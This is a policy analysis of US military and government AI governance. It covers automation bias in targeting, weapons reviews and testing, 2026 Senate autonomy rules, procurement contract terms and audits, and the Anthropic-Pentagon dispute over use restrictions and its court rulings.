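Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the definitions in the existing directive. That would be quicker than passing a new law, but it won't help much if the dangerous tool isn't a weapon. Gillibrand's approach of listing uses is better for such tools because it can single out the software that proposes whom to attack. Weather forecasts and maps also feed into strikes, but reviewing all of them as weapons would make little sense.

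### Deference to the machine

An officer's approval protects people only if the officer sometimes refuses for good reasons. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice, even when better evidence contradicts it, automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some of the students also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right, and told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed about 3% of them. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of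 the time.

These were students with nothing at stake, and trained officers may do better. But the students could quickly check a gauge they knew was correct. An officer who doubts a proposed target may have only old photographs and conflicting reports.

A short training course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

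Speed makes deference worse because checking takes time. In a hypothetical case, a model proposes 200 targets a day, of which 4%, or eight, are wrong. If a careful check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of the errors, fewer than one wrong target a day gets through, but the checking takes 100 hours a day, which would require more than twelve officers on eight-hour shifts. One officer working alone would also count as a human in the loop, but would have only about two minutes per target. If that officer accepted wrong advice as often as the students did, about five wrong targets would get through every day.

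A strike in the 2026 war with Iran may be a real example. A missile hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, killing 175 people, most of them young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed old data in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. The school's site had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. Baker argued that people had failed to update a database and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If he is right, an officer who spent ten more minutes on the target might have noticed the school. This is one scholar's account, and the Pentagon opened its own investigation.

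Commanders don't always have more time, and civilians can also die if a slow decision lets a rocket launcher fire again. But commanders can match the pace to the target, and they can usually take longer to check a building than a rocket launcher. The Pentagon could set a minimum checking time for fixed targets near civilians without slowing its missile defences.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects.

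The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Lawyers in the military services do most of these reviews, and the results are seldom public.

A lawyer can review a rifle once because it behaves in much the same way wherever a soldier fires it. An autonomous weapon may distinguish tanks from tractors in a desert but fail in a snow-covered village. The lawyer therefore needs test results from the places where commanders plan to use it, and should approve it only for those places. For the ranking model, a lawyer first has to decide whether advice to an officer is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, no weapons review takes place, though military lawyers may still advise on individual strikes.

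The Pentagon is also speeding up some reviews. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless something material has changed. Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed.

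Short deadlines are sensible for most counter-drone weapons, because the targets are machines and soldiers may die during paperwork delays. Sharing test data between services saves time without lowering the standard. The same deadlines would be much riskier for a weapon that looks for people, because ten days is not long enough to discover that the test data came from the wrong kind of terrain.

### Operational testing and the test office

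The military tests a weapon in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat, against people playing an enemy who jams signals, hides and deceives. A drone that recognises 98% of the tanks in a developer's pictures may do far worse once the enemy covers its tanks with branches.

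Each military service has its own agency for operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the people developing weapons to judge them. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major programme can't move into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. Cheap drones and software subscriptions may never need such a report, because many are too small to count as major programmes.

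Certifying a system that keeps changing is difficult even for a well-staffed office. With conventional software, testers can often trace which parts a change affects and rerun the tests for those parts. Retraining a neural network can alter its answers to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. If a full trial takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every two, the certified version is already about three updates old when the trial ends. Testers can automatically rerun a fixed set of old cases, but a model may improve on those cases and still have a new fault elsewhere, and detecting rare faults takes a very large number of trials.

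Data can also change while the software stays the same. If Baker's account of the school strike is correct, a perfect test of Maven's software would not have prevented it, because the error was in the list of buildings. Somebody needed to check the age of the data every time the system proposed a target.

The Pentagon has been shrinking the test office. In May 2025 Hegseth limited it to 46 people, about half its previous staff of 94. The administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services can still run trials, but the central office will have fewer people to challenge weak test plans, attend trials and read the raw data. Some of the old work may have been duplication, as Hegseth believed. The timing is still poor, because AI systems need repeated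 testing after they enter service, which is more work than a single trial before production.

### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. The draft would instruct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would turn the directive's review process into law.

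The committee also tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. The systems would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give operators enough information to monitor them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

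These features are easier to test than judgment. A tester can press the stop button with the radio jammed and see whether the system stops. Record-keeping is more complicated for language models, because the explanation a model writes for its ranking may not match the calculation that produced it. Keeping the inputs, the exact model version and the full ranked list would be safer than relying on that explanation, because investigators could run the case again.

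An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most useful entries because they are much more common than disasters. A munition that turns towards an ambulance and breaks off at the last second exposes the same fault as one that hits it. People will report such events only if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it.

The committee would also forbid any use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". But it didn't adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and a president who decides personally may still rely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

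Much of the committee's text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Some of its details are weaker than the headlines suggested:

- An approval would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar" variant, which could include a retrained model. Separate provisions call for fresh tests after changes, but leave much of the decision to the test director.
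- In a real conflict, an under secretary could waive the updated legal review before fielding. The current directive allows no such waiver.
- The defense secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if it had proved safer than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

The last exemption is defensible, since a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a supervised one spares lives. It needs honest tests, though.

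The Coons–Reed bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it might apply to the target-ranking model. But it exempts systems that are not weapon systems, which might exclude the model. The bill also uses different tests to assign weapons and AI capabilities to its higher risk level. A weapon qualifies if its failure could endanger human life, while an AI capability qualifies if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely harm the mission. A ranking tool that put a school on the target list would therefore qualify because of the data it used or the harm to the mission, and the children's deaths would not count separately. Placing every tool that recommends human targets in the higher level would fix this.

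None of this was law by early December. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 to 212 in July, but an attempt to open debate on the Senate's version failed, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported. According to War on the Rocks, Senate Democrats blocked the bill to protest the war with Iran, not because of AI. Kelly voted against it in committee over its cost and the war, even though it contained his provision.

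In the autumn, staff from the two chambers were still negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that might include the defence bill, and he told reporters its text might appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Because no compromise had been published, nobody outside the talks could tell which AI rules had survived. Greenberg Traurig's November list of unresolved differences didn't mention the AI rules, but it wasn't meant to be complete.

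If the bill lapses in January, rules like these would have a good chance of returning, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### China and the United Nations

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" afterwards but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to be "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

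Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" is a weak standard, because it covers both an officer who launches a loitering munition and one who approves a target every two minutes. Neither country could easily check the other's conduct, because a software update can turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that doesn't, with no visible change. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding is at least clear about which decision it covers, and the Senate's nuclear provision would make the US side of it law.

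UN talks have been slower. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. The members gave a group of experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by the same year, but none is in force. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution urging progress in a General Assembly committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. A treaty without those two could still influence arms makers and smaller armies, as the ban on landmines has, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons.

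### Objections to the rules

The common objection that rules slow American forces while rivals press ahead is a better argument for faster reviews with more staff than for fewer reviews. Delays do lead to deaths when troops lack a defence against drones, but the directive already exempts the defensive weapons for which seconds matter most, and it bans no type of autonomous weapon. A weapon also gives no advantage over China if enemy camouflage can fool it or soldiers refuse to trust it. The cuts to the test office make fast, careful reviews harder.

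Other critics think "appropriate" is too vague to bind anyone. The United States replies that no single level of involvement suits both a ship under missile attack and a raid on a house. That is true, but a rule this flexible is very hard to break. The Senate bill would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described this as essentially a ban, but it would ban little if the Pentagon alone decided what was appropriate. The Pentagon could keep the flexibility and still set a written level for each type of system, such as a maximum area and flight time for a munition, and hold commanders to it.

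The hardest objection to answer is that the Pentagon evaluates its own weapons. Its officials approve them, its lawyers review them, and its testers report on them. The Senate bill could make this worse. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems whose commander would also be their main operational tester, according to a bill summary by PolicyRisk. The same officer would then be responsible for getting drones into service and for judging whether they are ready.

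Hegseth has started setting up a similar command without waiting for Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a task force that handles operational testing, training and deployment together. The congressional version may not survive, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weak support for it in early December.

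Outsiders can't take over this work completely, because the test results would show an enemy how to defeat the weapons. But Congress can see secret results, and it created the test office for this purpose. If Congress turned the directive into law, a secretary also couldn't weaken it alone. However, War on the Rocks points out that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's directions on defence, and that Congress can't legally force a disobedient executive to comply. Congress's practical power is over money. It could restore the test office's budget and refuse to fund any target-ranking tool until the office reports how often officers using the tool catch its mistakes.

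## Buying AI as a way to shape it

Control of money lets Congress influence the Pentagon and lets agencies influence suppliers. Procurement appeals to light-touch advocates because a developer that dislikes a contract's terms can turn it down and keep selling to everyone else. Suppliers also tend to charge more for demanding terms, which gives officials some reason not to ask for too much.

Government agencies also answer to the public, so they can ask for safeguards that ordinary customers have little reason to pay for. This works only if agencies write those safeguards into their contracts and developers want federal money enough to accept them.

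### From requirement to renewal

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to help decide disability claims. It can ask for safety at every step of the purchase.

| Step | What the agency does | Where safety can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Describes the job | Lists the risks, such as wrongly refusing a sick person |
| Competition | Invites bids | Accepts bids only from suppliers that provide test results or an outside audit |
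| Evaluation | Compares the bids | Tries each model on old claims and weighs its errors against its price |
| Contract terms | Signs with the winner | Secures rights to retest the model, hear about changes and stop using it |
| Acceptance test | Checks the finished system | Refuses to use or pay for it until it passes |
| Renewal | Extends the contract or reopens it | Adds new terms, or drops a supplier that left faults unfixed |

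Russell Vought, who runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025 that cover most of these steps. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) covered buying it.

The agency's first and most important decision is whether the AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Vought presumed that AI used to decide eligibility for benefits qualifies. If the system is high-impact, the agency must test it before using it and write an impact assessment. An official who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Claimants must be able to get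 a human review and, where appropriate, appeal. If the agency can't meet these conditions, it must stop using the system.

A tool can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. This standard is stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which can exempt software that ranks targets from senior review because an officer chooses from the list.

In the purchasing memorandum, Vought told agencies to test competing systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and to keep the right to test the chosen system throughout the contract. An agency's own tests must use data that resembles real cases. The supplier should not be able to see this data, so that it cannot tune its model to the test. Vought encouraged but did not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version. This should be compulsory for high-impact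 systems, because an update can introduce errors that the acceptance test did not cover.

The exceptions are large. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a high-impact system by giving written reasons, and small pilot projects are exempt. Neither memorandum covers national security systems. Both also deal mainly with the agency's own use of AI. Neither requires developers, as a condition of sale, to have tested whether their models can help with biological weapons or to have protected the weights from theft, so a company could sell a benefits agency an excellent tool for processing claims while selling a dangerous model to other customers.

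### Neutrality as a contract term

Trump's July 2025 order on ideological neutrality used purchasing to influence how models answer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December, told agencies how to put the order's two principles into contracts. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

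Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. They should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

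An article in Lawfare criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is the more serious problem, since a developer can choose political questions that its model handles well. Independent testing would help much more with accuracy than with neutrality. A tester can check a date or a death toll, but deciding what counts as a neutral answer about abortion takes judgement, and this order leaves that judgement to someone who works for the president.

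Vought gave agencies three months to update their purchasing policies. Agencies could use the same paperwork to request the results of outside tests on hacking or biology. This would add little burden because the leading developers already have some of these results.

### The civilian clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent 2026 writing a standard clause for language models. Its March draft would have taken precedence over the seller's terms of service, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explained. It also banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

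GSA dropped the foreign-component ban in June, but companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the new draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the neutrality rules among the complaints. The final version, which took effect on 19 October, relaxed several terms but strengthened GSA's right to suspend a model.

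| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any in which a language model processes government data | Those in which the model is a material feature and handles the data directly |
| Neutrality | The model must be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas" | The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
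| Security incidents | Report any that affect a contractor handling government data | Report those that affect the model and may affect the data |

The most useful term for safety requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Without these terms, an agency could use a weakened model for months and not notice. But the warning goes to the government as a customer, and other customers may never hear of it. GSA could pass these warnings to CAISI, which could check whether the public version had changed too.

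### Audits as a condition of sale

None of these documents requires an outside audit of the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that governments require one before buying frontier AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. The buyer would specify which risks the audit covers, what accreditation the auditor needs, and how much confidence the audit must provide.

They describe four levels of confidence. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no company could honestly bid on a contract that required them today. They also want governments to require suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

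Brundage and colleagues call procurement a possible "middle-ground" between a rule for the whole industry and doing nothing, but concede that it would not fully address the risks. Some frontier developers don't sell to governments, and insurers, investors and business customers might not put enough pressure on them. Some have little interest in business customers or even in releasing a product. A procurement requirement would not apply to a company that builds a powerful model only for its own research.

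The proposed audit would cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. This is a big advantage over a contract term that applies only to the purchased model, because a developer could not satisfy the audit by taking care with only the product it sells to the government. Any improvements would also benefit everyone else.

### When a buyer has leverage

A government's influence over a supplier depends on its share of the supplier's sales, the cost of making a separate government version, and the alternatives each side has. In a hypothetical case, a developer has $10 billion in yearly sales and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer. The government demands a safeguard that would cost the developer $100 million a year to apply to all its models.

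If the government accounts for 2% of sales, the contract brings in $200 million and adds $60 million to profit. The developer would lose $40 million by agreeing, so it refuses. If the government accounts for 40%, the contract adds $1.2 billion to profit and the developer accepts. The developer breaks even when the government's share is about 3.3%.

Suppose the developer could build a separate government version with the safeguard for $40 million a year. It would accept the term even at 2%, because $60 million exceeds $40 million. But it would also choose the separate version at 40%, because that is still cheaper than changing the product for everyone. A large buyer can therefore get what it wants without improving the product the public uses. The safeguard spreads only if maintaining two versions costs more than upgrading one, or if other customers want it too.

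At 2%, the government could still get the safeguard on every model by paying about 20% more to cover the $40 million shortfall. It could also look for a rival supplier that already has the safeguard. Having several suppliers helps only if their costs differ, because five identical firms would all refuse.

Real frontier developers look much more like the 2% case. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and that no single customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is a little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

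Early in 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was still 14 times what it had been a year earlier. The company might have grown even faster with federal customers, but it could clearly grow without them.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested far more than these contracts are worth: $58.5 billion for AI and for networks that link its forces, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Of that, $46 billion is for computing infrastructure, which gives the Pentagon more influence over chipmakers and data centre builders than over model developers. Because the figure is a request, it also doesn't show what agencies spend on models. Defence-software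 firms such as Palantir, which earn much of their revenue from governments, are closer to the 40% case. Governments therefore have the most influence as buyers over companies that adapt models for them, and the least over companies that build the most capable models.

### The precedent of cloud security

Federal purchasing has set a wider standard before, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 and approves cloud services for government use. An outside assessor usually checks each service against NIST security controls. Once one agency has approved a service, others can reuse much of the work.

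The standard spread beyond federal agencies. State governments adopted a similar programme, and the Pentagon required contractors that keep sensitive defence information in the cloud to use services with equivalent security. Companies that never sold cloud services to the government therefore had to care about its rules. But big providers built separate government versions of their clouds, so ordinary customers did not automatically get the same protection.

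FedRAMP approval was expensive for newcomers. Providers commonly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and often waited a year or longer. A $1 million approval would cost 20% of annual sales for a start-up with $5 million in sales, but only 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. FedRAMP has since tried to automate more of its checks.

AI suppliers now face this cost too. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the new clause generally requires suppliers to keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services. A start-up can avoid getting its own approval by running its model on an approved cloud from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but it then depends on a company that sells competing AI.

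### Several suppliers or one

An agency that buys from one supplier has to review only one product's security and train its staff once, and it may get a discount. With two or more suppliers, it can compare the models' answers and switch if one becomes expensive or unsafe. The benefits agency might give most claims to one model and a tenth to another, which would cost more but keep a tested replacement ready.

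Without a replacement, the agency risks lock-in, meaning that switching becomes too expensive to be a realistic threat. Lock-in also weakens safety terms, since GSA's right to suspend a model at any time is of little use if suspending it stops claims from being processed. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also caps what the supplier owes toward removing its system at 25% of the affected order. On a $10 million order with removal costs of $6 million, the supplier would owe at most $2.5 million and the agency would pay at least $3.5 million.

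Vought's purchasing memorandum has sensible protections against vendor lock-in. Agencies are to seek data and models they can move elsewhere, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. They should test for obstacles to switching before they buy, and look for suppliers that have not worked with the government before.

Cheap introductory offers weaken these protections. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. The low price saves taxpayers money, but staff may come to rely on a product before its price rises. A supplier earning $1 also has almost no revenue to lose if it refuses a safety term.

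Many small firms have another problem because they adapt a large developer's model instead of building their own. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that they remain responsible for meeting the clause even if they don't control the model. A five-person company can't report a weakened safeguard if the developer hasn't disclosed it, and the company has little power to make the developer promise to disclose such changes. GSA could spare small firms these separate negotiations by collecting the reports directly from each large developer.

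### Government-owned computing

The Pentagon's $46 billion request would reduce a different kind of dependence. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the current practice of buying separate clusters of AI chips when they are needed "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". It proposes shared, government-owned infrastructure, with regional computing centres and smaller containerised units that troops could use near the fighting. Some of the money would still go to sites that contractors own and run.

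DefenseScoop reported a $29.5 billion plan, called the "AI Arsenal initiative", for supercomputers and secure data centres. Greenberg Traurig uses almost the same name for the $46 billion, so the two figures probably overlap and shouldn't be added together.

Owning the computers would make it easier to switch models. The Pentagon could run an open-weight model, or a private one whose developer agreed to supply the weights, without asking a cloud company for capacity. It could also keep a tested version running after the developer moved on to a new one. But it would still need somebody to build the models. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by thezvi's count, or about 17 times the Pentagon's request. The requested money could pay for a lot of military use, but probably not for a government laboratory that keeps up with the leading developers. The Pentagon would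 also depend more heavily on the few companies that make advanced chips.

Congress may not provide the money in this form. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. MeriTalk reported that House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and that the Senate's draft defence spending bill moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget. The appropriators objected mainly to the funding method. That objection is reasonable because chips age quickly and a one-time grant won't pay to replace them.

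### Regulation without a vote

Critics can reasonably call procurement a way to regulate without passing a law. GSA released its March draft through a routine update to its supplier catalogue instead of the usual rulemaking process, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA took two rounds of comments before it issued the final clause, but it did so as a deviation from its own regulations, with formal rulemaking to come later. A developer can refuse the terms, though refusing would be very hard for a firm that earns 40% of its revenue from the government.

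The objection is weak when a term concerns only the product the government buys. Any customer may insist on accurate answers, and Congress told the budget office to issue guidance on AI contracts. The objection is much stronger when a term governs what the company does elsewhere. Unfortunately, that includes the most useful safety term, an audit of the whole company.

Purchasing terms also change quickly. Vought's April memoranda replaced two from the Biden administration, one of them only about six months old. The December memorandum on neutrality expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. If the invented developer with 2% of its sales to government had to spend a one-off $150 million to meet a new term, it would need two and a half years to recover the money at $60 million a year. It would therefore refuse a term it expected to last only two years.

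Congress could deal with both problems by writing the audit requirement for suppliers of high-stakes AI into law and letting agencies set the terms for each product. An administration could then change its requirements for a claims tool, but it would need another vote in Congress to drop the audits or add demands about the rest of a company's business.

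## Who decides how the military may use a supplier's model

A supplier can also put its own terms into a government contract. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on two limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, and the administration responded with penalties that went far beyond ending the contract. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of that response, and they disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

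### "Any lawful use" and use restrictions

An "any lawful use" clause lets a buyer use a model for anything the law does not forbid. A use restriction is a buyer's promise not to use the model for a particular purpose, even a legal one.

An any-lawful-use clause permits any use that no law prohibits. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, so the clause covers them, subject to the law of war and the Pentagon's own directive. Where the law is contested, the government's own lawyers will be the first to decide what it allows, and they can be wrong for years. From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under orders from a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute behind the programme had never authorised it.

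A use restriction can fill a gap in the law, but someone has to interpret it. A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" clearly rules out tracking everyone in a city, but it may not rule out buying a million people's location records from a data broker and searching them for ten suspects. A ban on fully autonomous weapons may not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer. Letting the supplier decide such cases could leave a commander waiting for a company's answer, while letting the Pentagon decide them would allow it to weaken the restriction by interpreting it narrowly.

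### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute and relies mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with looser terms than the public version. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use these models to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

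For most of that year the Pentagon seems to have had no objection. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

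Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting the military's use of Claude in surveillance and in autonomous warfare. He wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

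The talks broke down in the last week of February. At a meeting on the 24th, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

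At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was applying the label, which lets officials exclude a supplier whose products might expose government systems to sabotage or tampering. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

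Hegseth's formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on two separate statutes. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about draft contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order covered every AI supplier, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. xAI had already accepted it for classified work. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit adds little to the rules the Pentagon already has to follow, and it weakens if the Pentagon loosens its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which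 was also tied to existing law.

OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software around the models. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the work, but his criticism had some basis, because terms tied to existing law don't fill the gaps in that law. But safety software run by the supplier could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and its restrictions on Claude Gov were only promises in a contract.

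The Pentagon found a replacement almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent the uses it objected to. One supplier's restriction protects the public only if its rivals insist on similar ones.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the designations. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and use another supplier. The issue was whether it had broken the law by going further. Under Trump's directive, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's, a company with a customer-service chatbot built on Claude could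 not have been a defence contractor.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk explained that Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon work but could still sell to other agencies.

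Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and sided with Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

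On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The announcement was consistent with Lin's ruling, which had left the other designation in place. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
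|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
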